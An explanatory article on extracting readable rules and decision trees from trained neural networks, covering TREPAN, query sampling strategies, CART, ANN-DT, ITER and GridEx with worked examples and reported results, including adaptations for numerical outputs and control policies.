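# Extracting rules from neural networks for regression and control

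## What it means to extract rules from a neural network

Rule extraction methods turn a trained neural network into a short set of if-then rules, or an equivalent decision tree, that a person can read and that gives nearly the same outputs as the network. Researchers have worked on these methods since the late 1980s, mostly for networks that assign each input to a class, such as "ill" or "healthy". Many other networks output a number, such as a price forecast, or control a machine by choosing an action every few moments. The methods must be changed to work with either kind.

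An ordinary feedforward network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers, and the same input always gives the same output. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A person can print out every weight and still not know what the network does. Craven (1996) gives two reasons in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*. The network has hundreds or thousands of weights, and it often represents an important feature of the problem as a pattern of activity across many units that also take part in other patterns. But anyone who can run the network can give it an input of their choosing, called a query, and record the output.

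Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, use a toy network small enough to check by hand. It judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big), and an output of 0.5 or more counts as "ripe". Only six different tomatoes are possible, so six queries settle the matter. The output is about 0.73 for the red medium and red big tomatoes and about 0.27 for the other four. As a rule list:

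```
if colour is red and size is big       then ripe
if colour is red and size is medium    then ripe
otherwise                              not ripe
```

And as a decision tree:

```
colour?
  yellow -> not ripe
  red    -> size?
              small  -> not ripe
              medium -> ripe
              big    -> ripe
```

Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is one rule, so the two forms are interchangeable. Either one is a surrogate, a readable model that stands in for the network. With numerical inputs, the conditions become limits ("diameter between 5 and 7 cm"), and a rule that puts a lower and an upper limit on each input defines a box in the space of inputs. No finite number of queries can test every point in a box, so the surrogate is usually an approximation, and its quality has to be measured. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's on a stated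 set of inputs, while accuracy is how closely a model's outputs match the true values in the data. A surrogate that reproduces all of the network's outputs, including its mistakes, has perfect fidelity but imperfect accuracy.

### What a method needs to know about the network

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) sorts the early methods along five dimensions. Later surveys mostly kept the dimension that describes how closely a method examines the network's internals. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) includes it in a review of 89 papers.

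Decompositional extraction uses the network's weights to work out which incoming values switch on each hidden and output unit. It then chains these conditions into rules that run from the inputs to the output. This requires full access to the network and usually assumes that every unit is close to fully on or fully off, though Craven objects that hidden units often use values in between. The search can also require a lot of computation. A unit with n yes/no inputs allows 3ⁿ possible conditions, since each input can appear as true, as false or not at all. Using the signs of the weights reduces this to 2ⁿ, which is still about a million for twenty inputs.

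Rules derived from a network's weights can be exact. Lal and Mithal derived the tomato rules this way, without querying the network, and their method gives rules that match the network on every possible input. The method requires categorical inputs, so numerical ones must be binned first. They concede that decompositional methods generally produce less readable rules than methods that ignore the weights.

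Pedagogical extraction learns the surrogate from the network's inputs and outputs alone. It requires only the ability to query the network and some idea of which inputs are worth querying. According to *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018), Craven and Shavlik introduced the approach in 1994 and Andrews and colleagues named it a year later. It works equally well on an ensemble of networks or on a model that is not a network. However, a surrogate that agrees with the network on the queried inputs may still disagree with it on others.

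Eclectic methods fall between the two because they examine the units but produce rules that connect inputs directly to outputs. The boundaries between the categories are not sharp. Lal and Mithal list Thrun's validity interval analysis as pedagogical, although it checks a proposed rule by passing ranges of values through the network layer by layer, which requires the weights.

### TREPAN, a pedagogical method for classification

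Craven's algorithm, TREPAN, treats extraction as an ordinary learning problem, except that the network can label as many examples as the learner needs. It starts by running the training examples through the network and replacing their true labels with the network's outputs. If the network classifies a sick patient as healthy, the surrogate is trained to classify that patient as healthy too.

A standard tree learner divides a fixed data set into smaller and smaller parts, so it chooses the tests deep in the tree from only a few examples. TREPAN makes up the shortfall with queries. In Craven's classification experiments, every node had to have 10,000 inputs before the algorithm chose a test or a class for it. To generate realistic inputs, TREPAN models the training data one input variable at a time. For a variable with a few possible values, it records how often each occurs. For a numerical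 variable, it places a narrow bell curve on every observed value and adds the curves up, so that new values tend to fall near old ones. It then draws a value for each variable, subject to the conditions on the path down to the node. Drawing the variables separately loses the connections between them, such as the tendency of taller people to be heavier. TREPAN recovers some of these connections by re-estimating the model at a node if a statistical test finds that the examples reaching it differ from those higher up. On some of Craven's tasks, the choice of query inputs mattered a great deal.

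The tree grows best-first, which means that TREPAN always expands the leaf where it has the most fidelity to gain:

priority of a leaf = (share of inputs that reach it) × (1 − fidelity at that leaf)

A leaf that receives 40% of the inputs and matches the network on 90% of them has priority 0.04. It comes before a leaf that receives 10% of the inputs and matches the network on 70% of those, which has priority 0.03.

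TREPAN uses information gain to choose a test. The entropy of a set of labelled inputs is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of inputs in each class and the sum is over the classes. It is 0 when all the inputs belong to one class and 1 when two classes split the set evenly. The gain of a test is the entropy before the split minus the size-weighted average entropy of the parts after it.

TREPAN uses an unusual kind of test, called an m-of-n test, which holds when at least m of its n conditions hold. For example, "at least 2 of fever, cough and no vaccination" replaces three separate rules, one for each pair. Trying all such tests would take too long, so TREPAN begins with the best single condition and repeatedly tries adding another, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. At each step it keeps the two best candidates, and it rejects any addition that does not make a statistically significant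 change to how the test divides the inputs.

TREPAN makes a node a permanent leaf once all its inputs fall in one class and there are enough of them to conclude, at a chosen confidence level, that the share of exceptions is below a tolerance ε. The required number is z²(1 − ε)/ε, where z depends on the confidence level. At 99% confidence and a tolerance of 5%, this is about 103 inputs. The user also limits the size of the tree, to 31 internal nodes in these experiments. Among the trees produced during growth, TREPAN returns the one that agreed best with the network on held-out examples.

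Craven tested the algorithm on six classification tasks: finding protein-coding regions in DNA, diagnosing heart disease, predicting stress in English words (the NETtalk data), finding promoters (the DNA sites where gene copying begins), diagnosing telephone-line faults, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. For comparison, he trained C4.5, a standard tree learner, directly on the data. Fidelity here is the percentage of unseen test examples on which the tree and the network choose the same class.

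| Task | Fidelity of TREPAN tree (%) | Accuracy: network (%) | Accuracy: TREPAN (%) | Accuracy: C4.5 (%) | Internal nodes: TREPAN | Internal nodes: C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 94.1 | 93.1 | 90.4 | 9.0 | 153.3 |
| Heart disease | 96.0 | 84.5 | 83.2 | 74.6 | 10.7 | 15.5 |
| NETtalk | 91.0 | 87.2 | 83.9 | 80.9 | 26.2 | 87.8 |
| Promoters | 89.1 | 90.6 | 87.4 | 85.0 | 11.7 | 7.0 |
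| Telephone faults | 89.3 | 65.3 | 63.3 | 60.7 | 9.5 | 35.0 |
| Voting | 96.8 | 92.2 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 11.5 | 11.2 |

(The telephone "network" is really an ensemble of twenty.)

Fidelity ranges from 89% to 97%, and the extracted tree is more accurate than the C4.5 tree on every task. Craven chose tasks on which networks outperform trees, which is reasonable because there would otherwise be no reason to extract a tree from the network.

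Some of these fidelity figures are more impressive than others, though, because two models that are both usually right must usually agree. On protein coding, with accuracies of 94.1% and 93.1%, the tree and the network must agree on at least 87.2% of the examples, regardless of what the tree has learned about the network. On heart disease, the accuracies guarantee only 67.7% agreement, so the 96.0% fidelity there is much better evidence that the tree follows the network itself, including its errors.

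Node counts can also understate a tree's size. The promoter trees have about 12 internal nodes, but their m-of-n tests contain 105.5 conditions in total, compared with 7 for C4.5. The m-of-n tests still helped on that task, where a TREPAN tree with a single such test matched the network better than much larger trees with one condition per node. Best-first growth mattered less. A version that added a whole level of the tree at a time reached about the same fidelity, and the main advantage of adding one node at a time is that the user can stop at any size.

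### When the output is a number

Most extraction methods assume that the network outputs a class, as El Mekkaoui and colleagues note, and continuous outputs are usually divided into ranges first. For example, when Craven applied TREPAN to a network that forecast an exchange rate, he reduced the forecast to "up" or "down". This discards the size of the movement, which may be what the user cares about.

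Several parts of TREPAN have to change if the surrogate is to predict the network's numerical output. If the network outputs 0.73 and the surrogate outputs 0.70, their agreement has to be measured as a distance, and someone has to decide how to average distances over many inputs and how large a distance is acceptable. Information gain is calculated from class counts, so splits need another criterion, such as how much they narrow the spread of the network's outputs on either side. The stopping rule also fails, because the algorithm may never reach a region where the network outputs exactly the same number everywhere.

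Each leaf also needs an output, which can be constant or linear. A constant rule gives one fixed number throughout its region, and a linear rule gives a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Suppose a network's output rises evenly from 0 to 100 as its single input goes from 0 to 1. One constant rule, set at 50, is wrong by as much as 50. Ten constant rules of equal width reduce the worst error to 5. One linear rule is exact, but with thirty inputs it would have thirty weights, which brings back some of the difficulty of understanding the original network.

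### When the network controls something

Control adds a different difficulty, which a thermostat can illustrate. Once a minute, a controller reads the room temperature and turns a heater on or off. Over the next minute, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The temperature is the *state* and the heater setting is the *action*. After each minute the controller receives a *reward*, which in this example is the negative of the temperature's distance from 20 degrees. A *policy* is the function that picks an action for each state, such as "heat below 20, otherwise off". The *return* is the total reward over one run.

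Say the room is at 18 degrees and the run has three minutes left. Under that policy the temperature goes to 19, 20 and 19, and the return is −1 + 0 − 1 = −2. If the controller instead leaves the heater off for the first minute and then follows the policy, the temperature goes to 17, 18 and 19, and the return is −6. These two returns are the *Q-values* of "on" and "off" at 18 degrees. A Q-value is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on.

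Reinforcement learning trains a network from rewards, without a list of correct actions. In Q-learning, a common form, the network outputs an estimated Q-value for every action, and the controller takes the action with the highest value. Although the outputs are numbers, the controller is choosing among actions, which can be treated as classes, so a classification method can still be used. Craven used TREPAN in this way on a network that dispatched lifts. If the action is a number, such as how far to open a valve, the problems of numerical output still apply.

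The closed loop adds a new difficulty because the controller's actions affect which states it encounters next. When a surrogate misclassifies one tomato, the next tomato is unaffected. But suppose a surrogate thermostat matches the network at 18 degrees and above, the full range the network encounters on an ordinary day, but wrongly leaves the heater off below 18, where nobody queried the network. Its fidelity on the recorded states is 100%. If someone opens a window and the room drops to 17, the surrogate leaves the heater off, so the room keeps cooling and the surrogate keeps repeating its mistake.

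### Explaining a network and replacing it

Some people extract rules to understand a network that will stay in use. Craven's examples include a doctor who wants reasons to trust a diagnostic system, and a scientist who hopes the network has found a relationship in the data that nobody had noticed. Others extract rules to replace the network, because rules are easier to edit than weights and a programmer can translate them into a database query.

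Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) extracted rules for the second purpose in *From MLPs to Logic*. They trained a network on breast-cancer data, fitted a decision tree to its outputs, turned the tree into 14 rules and compiled the rules into a new predictor. The network was 94% accurate and the 14 rules were 89% accurate. Deleting three rules raised the rules' accuracy to 92%, and the most compact version they report reaches 92% with four rules.

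Those deletions have no downside if the rules will replace the network, but they might be a loss if the rules are meant to explain it. A rule can lower accuracy because it reproduces one of the network's mistakes, and a reader who wants to know how the network goes wrong needs that rule. Accuracy alone can't show whether a deleted rule was of this kind. Alsowail and colleagues treat accuracy and faithfulness to the network as separate questions. They take the step from tree to rules as exact and the step from network to tree as an approximation, which they assess by fidelity.

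In control, a surrogate can fully serve one of the two purposes while failing at the other. In the thermostat example, heating at exactly 20 degrees takes the room to 21 and not heating takes it to 19, with a one-point penalty either way. If the surrogate heats at 20 and the network does not, the surrogate swings between 20 and 21 while the network swings between 19 and 20. Both get the same return, but they choose the same action only half the time on the states that the network visits.

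## Choosing the inputs on which the network is queried

A small surrogate cannot match the network everywhere, so the choice of queries decides where it matches well. Fitting a surrogate means picking, from all the models of a permitted size, the one that disagrees least with the network on average:

minimise over g: the average of loss(g(x), f(x)), with x drawn from Q

Here f is the network, g is the surrogate, the loss measures how much their outputs differ, for example by the squared difference, and Q is the probability distribution from which the queries are drawn. The formula doesn't use the true values in the data.

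The output of the network from the previous section rises evenly from 0 to 100 as its single input goes from 0 to 1. If the surrogate is allowed one constant rule and differences are squared, the best constant is the average of the network's outputs over the queries. Queries spread evenly over the range give 50. If the real inputs are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, queries drawn from them give 90. Each constant is optimal for its own Q, but on the real inputs 50 is wrong by 40 on average and 90 by only 5.

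The choice of inputs would hardly matter if the surrogate could copy the network exactly. Some models can be copied exactly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a 2020 proof that a single decision tree can reproduce any random forest (a large set of trees that vote). But even the smallest such tree may be far too large to read.

### Ways of generating queries

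The simplest scheme queries the network only on the training inputs. It relabels the training data with the network's outputs, as in TREPAN's first step, and fits the surrogate to the result. In *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for explaining model decisions, this takes only a few lines of code. Every query is realistic, but few training examples reach the deeper nodes of the tree, and the scheme creates no new ones.

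Uniform sampling draws each input's value separately, anywhere between its lowest and highest observed values. Craven considers this reasonable for someone who wants equal fidelity across the whole input space. Engineers who build surrogates for slow simulators also spread their queries widely, often by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into equal slices and takes one value from each. With many inputs, however, these points may lie far from the observed data. *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026) therefore recommends balancing queries near the data with queries across the whole space.

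Much of the input space can be empty, as *GridEx* (Sabbatini, Ciatto and Omicini, 2021) shows. Its algorithm encloses the training data in one large box, cuts it into smaller boxes and discards those that contain no training examples. On an energy-efficiency data set with eight inputs, the remaining boxes filled 9.7% of the large box but contained every test example. Uniform sampling would have put about nine in ten queries where there was no data. On a power-plant data set with four inputs, however, the remaining boxes filled 93.8% of the large box.

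GridEx then adds random queries inside each box that it keeps, 15 per box in the experiments, so that a box with one or two training examples has enough network outputs for a usable average. An older algorithm, ITER, has no step that discards empty regions. On the power-plant data it produced 329 boxes, of which only 16 contained training examples.

TREPAN draws from a model of the data that treats each variable separately. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead use a weighted sum of multi-dimensional bell curves. One curve might cover tall, heavy people and another short, light people, so the model keeps some of the correlation between height and weight. To split a leaf, the algorithm picks a curve at random, weighted by its share of the probability inside the leaf's box. It then draws an input from the part of that curve inside the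 box, so every query lands in the leaf.

An earlier method, born-again trees, samples from the whole distribution and discards the points that don't reach the leaf in question, which leaves few points for deep leaves. Bastani and colleagues compared it with their own method by extracting ten trees with each from a random forest that predicts diabetes risk. With 20,000 samples, two trees from their method had the same test at 67% of corresponding nodes on average, compared with 25% for born-again trees. Readers have little reason to trust the details of a tree that would change on the next run.

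Other samplers stay close to individual training examples. *ANN-DT* (Schmitz, Aldrich and Gouws, 1999) queries the network on points interpolated from the training data and accepts networks with numerical outputs. According to *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models* (Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm, 2021), ANN-DT picks a random point within a fixed distance of a training example. SMOTE, a technique from work on rare classes, picks a point between a training example and one of its near neighbours. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) draws all its queries from a ball around a single input, so its surrogate covers only that neighbourhood.

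Active learning uses the outputs collected so far to choose the next queries, typically where the learner's own model is most uncertain. *Active learning-based pedagogical rule extraction* (Junqué de Fortuny and Martens, 2014) introduced ALPA, which uses the original model's uncertainty instead. The version that Arzamasov and colleagues tested takes the training examples with the least certain outputs, pairs each with its nearest neighbour in the other predicted class, and adds points on the line between them. This puts more queries near the class boundary, where a small tree easily makes mistakes.

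A network that outputs a number has no class boundary, so a natural substitute is to query where its outputs vary most within a single rule's region. This also changes Q. If the rule predicts a constant, computed as the average output over these queries, that constant will be biased towards the outputs in the most heavily queried parts of the region.

### Combinations that never occur

Many samplers draw each input independently, which can cause serious errors when the inputs depend on each other. Suppose a greenhouse has two thermometers whose readings, x₁ and x₂, are always equal and are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The greenhouse uses 100x₁ litres of water a day. A network trained on this data could learn 100x₁, 50x₁ + 50x₂, or 300x₁ − 200x₂. All three are exact when the readings are equal, so the data give no reason to prefer one. Say the network has learned 300x₁ − 200x₂.

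A sampler that draws the two readings separately will produce pairs such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), for which the network outputs 300 and −200 litres. Modelling each reading perfectly would not prevent this, because the sampler would still draw them independently. Suppose a tree fitted to these samples splits at x₁ = 0.5 and has a constant rule on each side. Below the split, x₁ averages 0.25 while x₂ still averages 0.5, so the rule's output is 300 × 0.25 − 200 × 0.5 = −25. The error in this table is the square root of the average squared difference from the network's output on real days.

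| Surrogate | Output when x₁ is below 0.5 | Output otherwise | Error on real days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree fitted to relabelled training data | 25 | 75 | 14 |
| Tree fitted to separately drawn readings | −25 | 125 | 52 |
| One constant rule, fitted to relabelled training data | 50 | 50 | 29 |

The tree fitted to separately drawn readings does worse than a tree with no splits. It also predicts negative water use, which the network never does on a real day.

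Re-estimating the model at a node, as TREPAN does, would correct the two outputs here. Among the examples with x₁ below 0.5, x₂ is also below 0.5, so the average returns to 25. Later splits would still depend partly on pairs that never occur. Sampling near whole training examples avoids most of this problem. Adding random noise of about 0.02 to each reading in a real pair typically changes the network's output by about 7 litres.

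Still, the impossible pairs contain information about the network. If the first thermometer sticks at 1 on a cold day, the network's output will be close to 300 litres, and only queries with unequal readings could reveal this in advance. Relabelled training data cannot show which thermometer the network relies on, since a split on x₂ fits exactly as well as a split on x₁. Someone who wants to know how the network handles a faulty sensor should therefore query such pairs, but including them makes a description of ordinary days worse.

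### Craven's experiments with TREPAN's queries

Craven tried three changes to TREPAN's sampling on the six classification tasks from the previous section. He measured each tree's fidelity on held-out real examples as TREPAN added each node. The first change, dropping the re-estimation at individual nodes, made almost no difference on any task. The second replaced the model of the data with uniform sampling, and the third dropped the extra queries and used only relabelled training data.

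| Task | Examples in data set | Fidelity with uniform sampling | Fidelity without extra queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 20,000 | no considerable loss | little difference |
| Heart disease | 303 | considerably worse | worse |
| NETtalk | 5,438 | considerably worse | worse |
| Promoters | 468 | no considerable loss | worse |
| Telephone faults | 2,686 | considerably worse | better |
| Voting | 435 | no considerable loss | little difference |

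Uniform sampling was most harmful on the telephone task, where TREPAN refined its tree in regions with hardly any data. Dropping the extra queries there raised fidelity from 89.3% to over 95%. Craven attributes this to known dependencies among the task's inputs, which TREPAN's sampler ignores, making many of its queries misleading. The sampler was therefore largely why the fidelity reported earlier was only 89.3%, and a tree of readable size could be much more faithful. On protein coding, he thinks the extra queries added little because the training set was already very large.

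Craven measured fidelity on real examples, which favours queries that resemble the data. His results don't show whether the trees built from uniformly sampled queries described the network better on other inputs.

### A comparison on thirty data sets

Arzamasov and colleagues compared many more samplers, on 30 data sets. They gave each method 100 or 400 training examples and repeated every experiment on 25 random splits of the data. They trained a random forest or boosted trees (an ensemble in which each new tree corrects the earlier ones). For most samplers, they then generated enough new inputs to bring the total to 100,000, labelled these with the ensemble's outputs, and fitted a decision tree to the original and new examples together. The original examples kept their true labels, because the main aim was to get a more accurate tree from little data. The baseline was a tree fitted to the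 original examples alone.

Almost every sampler improved the accuracy of trees that could grow freely. But when the researchers limited trees to eight leaves or tuned the number of leaves, and used 400 training examples, uniform sampling, TREPAN's separate modelling of each input and ALPA's boundary sampling all tended to make the trees less accurate than the baseline. Junqué de Fortuny and Martens had reported that ALPA beat ordinary rule learners on 25 data sets in both accuracy and fidelity, but they did not restrict the size of their rule sets, which may explain the disagreement.

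Four samplers improved both accuracy and fidelity for trees of limited size: ANN-DT's scheme, SMOTE, kernel density estimation on all inputs jointly, and MUNGE. The joint kernel method picks a whole training example and adds random noise to every input. MUNGE changes a random selection of an example's inputs by amounts that depend on the distance to its nearest neighbour. All four start from a complete example, so they largely preserve the relationships between inputs. The joint kernel method closed 20–60% of the accuracy gap between the baseline tree and the ensemble, but it did not help in every run. With a random forest, 400 examples and a tuned number of leaves, it did better than the baseline in 479 of 750 runs and worse in 207.

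The study covers only two-class problems with continuous inputs, and none of the models it queried was a neural network. Unrealistic queries may do more harm with networks, because a tree ensemble's output stays constant beyond its outermost split, while a network's can keep rising. When Arzamasov and colleagues fitted trees to synthetic examples alone, the results hardly changed. In *NeuroRule* (2026), however, rule sets distilled from neural networks with synthetic inputs were less accurate on the original samples than those distilled with the original data. *NeuroRule* attributes this to the networks' inaccurate class boundaries where training data were sparse.

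Much less evidence exists for numerical outputs, which Arzamasov and colleagues left to future work. Bastani and colleagues compared their method with CART, a standard tree learner that generates no queries. For a network predicting cars' fuel economy, the average squared difference between tree and network was 2.37 with their method and 2.59 with CART. For one predicting students' grades, it was 4.27 and 5.10. The gap was wider for a controller that swings up a pendulum, at 0.56 and 1.66. These results favour generating queries, but they don't show which sampler is best.

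Real inputs, if available, are better than synthetic ones, and they don't need labels because the network supplies them. In the 2021 study, trees fitted with at most 10,000 unlabelled real inputs tended to be more accurate than those fitted with 100,000 points from the joint kernel method. Craven suggests using uncharacterised DNA sequences or saved sensor readings from a robot. Such recordings are easy to make for a controller, but they contain only the states that the network's own actions led to. Some methods therefore also collect states by running the surrogate.

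## Rules that predict a constant

A constant rule copies the network well only where the network's output hardly changes, so the difficulty is finding such regions. The simplest approach is to train an ordinary regression tree on the queries and the network's outputs, using an algorithm such as CART (1984). Martens, Huysmans and colleagues count CART among the pedagogical methods that can handle numerical outputs in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*.

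### Splitting where the outputs differ most

Suppose a network forecasts a kiosk's ice-cream sales from the day's temperature and humidity. Someone has queried it six times:

| Temperature (°C) | Humidity (%) | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 10 |
| 14 | 40 | 12 |
| 18 | 80 | 14 |
| 22 | 50 | 30 |
| 26 | 70 | 32 |
| 30 | 90 | 34 |

A surrogate with only one rule does best by giving the average output, 22. Its average squared error is then the variance of the six outputs, about 102.7. CART tries every way of dividing the queries with a limit on one input, and keeps the split that lowers the variance most:

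reduction = variance before the split − (share on the left × variance on the left) − (share on the right × variance on the right)

With six queries and two inputs, there are ten splits to try. A limit of 20 degrees puts 10, 12 and 14 on one side and 30, 32 and 34 on the other. The variance on each side is about 2.7, so the reduction is 100. No other temperature limit gets above 60.5, and the best humidity limit, 85%, gets 28.8. CART therefore splits at 20 degrees:

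```
if temperature is below 20   then 12
otherwise                    32
```

It then repeats the process on each side, using only the queries that fall there, until the tree reaches the user's size limit.

The reduction also equals the share on the left times the share on the right times the squared difference between the two averages. Here that is ½ × ½ × 20² = 100. CART therefore tends to choose splits that separate large groups. Suppose one limit could cut off a region that holds 1% of the queries, where the network's output is 100 units higher than elsewhere. That split would reduce the variance by 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99, slightly less than an even split with a difference of 20 would. In a short tree, the rare region may never get its own rule.

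CART is also greedy, as *Synthetic Combinations* (2023) notes. At each node it takes the best available split without checking what later splits could achieve. For example, a network might output 100 when exactly one of two valves is open and 0 otherwise. Splitting on either valve leaves an average of 50 on both sides, so neither split reduces the error, although splitting on one valve and then the other would copy the network exactly. If a third, irrelevant input happens to vary slightly with the output among the queries, CART will split on that instead.

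A tree that learns from measurements also learns their noise if it grows too deep, so the user has to prune it. A network's outputs contain no noise, because the same input always gives the same output. Martens and colleagues make this point about classification, where relabelling the data with the model's outputs removes the overlap between classes. Extra splits therefore rarely harm fidelity, and the main reason to limit them is to keep the tree readable. But fewer splits make the predictions coarser. The two ice-cream rules jump from 12 to 32 at 20 degrees, even if the network's forecast rises smoothly there.

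### ANN-DT: splitting on the inputs that move the output

ANN-DT, the 1999 algorithm that queries the network at points interpolated from the training data, grows the same kind of tree, in which each node tests one input. Schmitz and colleagues tried a new way of choosing that input, based on how significantly each input affects the network's output rather than on which split would lower the variance most.

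In the greenhouse network from the previous section, 300x₁ − 200x₂, the two thermometers agree on every real day, so the variance criterion cannot distinguish between them. But raising only the first reading by 0.1 increases the network's output by 30 litres, while raising only the second by the same amount lowers it by 20. A criterion based on sensitivity would therefore favour the first thermometer. It would also solve the valve problem, because switching either valve always changes the output by 100, while the irrelevant third input never changes it. Once the tree has split on one valve, splitting on the other leaves a constant output in each leaf.

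Sensitivity can mislead too. If the output repeatedly rises and falls as one input increases, the network is very sensitive to that input, but no single threshold separates high outputs from low ones. Splitting the tree on that input adds a rule and improves the predictions very little, whereas the variance criterion would favor a split that reduces the variance immediately. Sensitivity also identifies only the input, so the algorithm still has to find a good threshold.

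Schmitz and colleagues report that their criterion has significant benefits over minimising variance "in certain cases", and that ANN-DT compared favourably with CART in three case studies. ANN-DT also differs from plain CART in its queries, so the comparison with CART doesn't show that the criterion was responsible for the improvement. The queries alone may explain much of it, since in Arzamasov and colleagues' comparison the same sampling improved small classification trees grown by an ordinary learner.

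### ITER: growing boxes from points

A tree divides the whole input space from the top down. Huysmans, Baesens and Vanthienen (2006), in *ITER*, start from single points and build boxes outwards:

1. Place one or more tiny boxes at random in the input space.
2. Consider the strip next to each face of each box (with two inputs, a box has four such strips). Average the network's outputs over the training examples in the strip, adding random queries if there are too few examples.
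3. Find the box and strip whose average outputs are closest, and expand that box into that strip. A box may not overlap another one.
4. Repeat until the boxes cover the space, no box can expand, or the number of steps reaches a limit. If no box can expand and some space remains, start new boxes there.

The user sets the width of the strips and a threshold, the largest difference in average output that still permits an expansion. Take the network whose output rises evenly from 0 to 100 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, with strips 0.1 wide and a threshold of 22. A box that starts at 0 first expands to 0.1, where its average output is 5. The next strip averages 15, a difference of 10, so the box expands again. It keeps growing until it reaches 0.4 and averages 20. The next strip averages 45, a difference of 25, so the box stops growing and becomes the rule "if the input is between 0 and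 0.4, then 20".

The network's outputs inside that box range from 0 to 40. This spread can exceed the threshold of 22 because the threshold applies to the difference between two averages and does not directly limit how much the output varies within a box.

ITER's best-known fault is that it can leave gaps. In this arrangement of four boxes over two inputs, A to D are the boxes and the dot is uncovered space:

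```
D D C C C
D D C C C
D D . B B
A A A B B
A A A B B
```

No box can expand into the gap in the centre. Because A must remain a box, it could expand upwards only along its full width, and it would then overlap D. Each of the other boxes is blocked by a neighbour in the same way. The surrogate therefore has no output for an input in the gap.

Huysmans and colleagues suggest filling gaps with additional small boxes or using narrower strips. With many inputs, adding small boxes can produce too many rules for a person to read. Narrower strips require more steps, and ITER is already slow because each step expands one box in one direction. When Sabbatini and colleagues tested ITER for their GridEx paper, they doubled the strip width from the suggested 0.05 to 0.1 and allowed 600 steps. On four of six data sets, ITER used all 600 steps without covering the training data. It had no output for 9.1%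 of the test examples on the power-plant data, 7.8% on wine quality and 6.7% on gas-turbine emissions.

### GridEx: cutting a grid and merging it

In *Hypercube-Based Methods for Symbolic Knowledge Extraction*, Sabbatini, Ciatto and colleagues (2022) say that a good set of boxes would cover the whole input space without overlaps, use few boxes, and group inputs with similar outputs. They concede that no method can satisfy all these conditions at once, especially with many inputs. GridEx deliberately gives up full coverage by ignoring regions that contain no data.

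After cutting its outer box into equal parts and dropping the empty ones, GridEx computes the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the network's outputs in each remaining box. If the standard deviation is at most a threshold θ, the box is finished and its constant is the average output. Otherwise GridEx cuts the box again in the next round. The standard deviation is the typical size of the rule's error on the inputs that GridEx has queried in the box, so θ sets how large that error can be before GridEx cuts the box again.

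After each round, GridEx merges finished boxes that lie next to each other. It begins with the pair whose combined outputs have the lowest standard deviation, and stops when any further merger would push the standard deviation above θ. When the permitted rounds run out, the remaining boxes become rules even if their outputs still vary too much.

Sabbatini and colleagues illustrate the cutting with an example that has two inputs and a standard deviation threshold of 2. GridEx first cuts the outer box into four, two of which are empty. Of the other two, one has a standard deviation of 1.5 and becomes a rule. The other has a standard deviation of 2.1, so GridEx cuts it into nine. Five of those are empty and three become rules. GridEx cuts the last one into four, only one of which contains data. The result is five rules before any merging.

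GridEx cuts at fixed places, whatever the network does there. Suppose a network outputs 0 when its single input is below 0.55 and 100 when it is above. CART can copy this with one split if it has enough queries near 0.55. GridEx, if it cuts each box in half, never cuts at 0.55. After two rounds, the box from 0.5 to 0.75 still contains the jump, and its constant, 80, is off by 80 below the jump and by 20 above it.

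On a smooth output, both methods can produce more rules than necessary. For the network whose output rises evenly from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 10, GridEx cuts the input range into quarters and cannot merge any of them, although three equal boxes would meet the threshold. CART would also need four rules, because the best first split of an even slope is in the middle.

The number of boxes is a bigger problem, because cutting each of k inputs into p parts turns one box into pᵏ boxes. Cutting each input in half gives 4 boxes with two inputs, 1,024 with ten and over a million with twenty. CART adds one rule per split, however many inputs there are, though some networks need a very large set of boxes whichever method is used. GridEx drops empty boxes, which keeps it practical when the data fill a small part of the space. Sabbatini and colleagues warn that the number of boxes can still grow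 exponentially when the data are spread evenly through the space. They recommend only one or two rounds of cutting, with two or three parts per input, and prefer two rounds of halving to one round of cutting into four. Both give the same fidelity, but two rounds of halving leave finished boxes whole.

An adaptive version of GridEx reduces the growth. It ranks the inputs by how well they predict the output, then cuts important inputs into more parts and leaves unimportant ones uncut. The user has to choose the cut-offs for importance, and Sabbatini and colleagues suggest doing this by trial and error. The ranking uses linear correlation, which can miss an input that matters. For example, if sales rise with temperature up to 30 degrees and then fall just as steeply, the correlation between temperature and sales may be close to zero, and GridEx might never cut the temperature range.

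GridEx can also leave an input without a rule, although its creators first presented it as the solution to ITER's gaps and the 2022 paper calls it exhaustive by design. Sabbatini and Calegari (2024) acknowledge in *Achieving Complete Coverage with Hypercube-Based Symbolic Knowledge-Extraction Techniques* that it has no output for an input in a discarded box. In the 2021 tests this affected at most 1.3% of test examples, far fewer than with ITER, but those examples came from the same data sets as the training examples. On the energy-efficiency data, the rules leave most of the outer box uncovered, so a building unlike those in the data would probably get no output.

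For an input that no box covers, Sabbatini and Calegari use the rule of the nearest box. They offer several ways to measure "nearest", and the one that needs the least computation, distance to the box's centre, can pick the wrong box. If one box runs from 0 to 10 and another from 12 to 13, an input of 10.5 is closer to the large box but gets the small box's constant, because it is 5.5 from the large box's centre and only 2 from the small one's. Measuring to the corners reduces this problem, but a box with k inputs has 2ᵏ corners. All of these methods also extend a constant into a region where nobody has compared it with the network. Querying the network in the gap would be safer, if it is still available.

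A tree covers every possible input, since each split sends an input one way or the other. Its outputs may still be unreliable in regions without data, where a leaf gives the same constant as it does near the data.

### Comparing the three methods on six data sets

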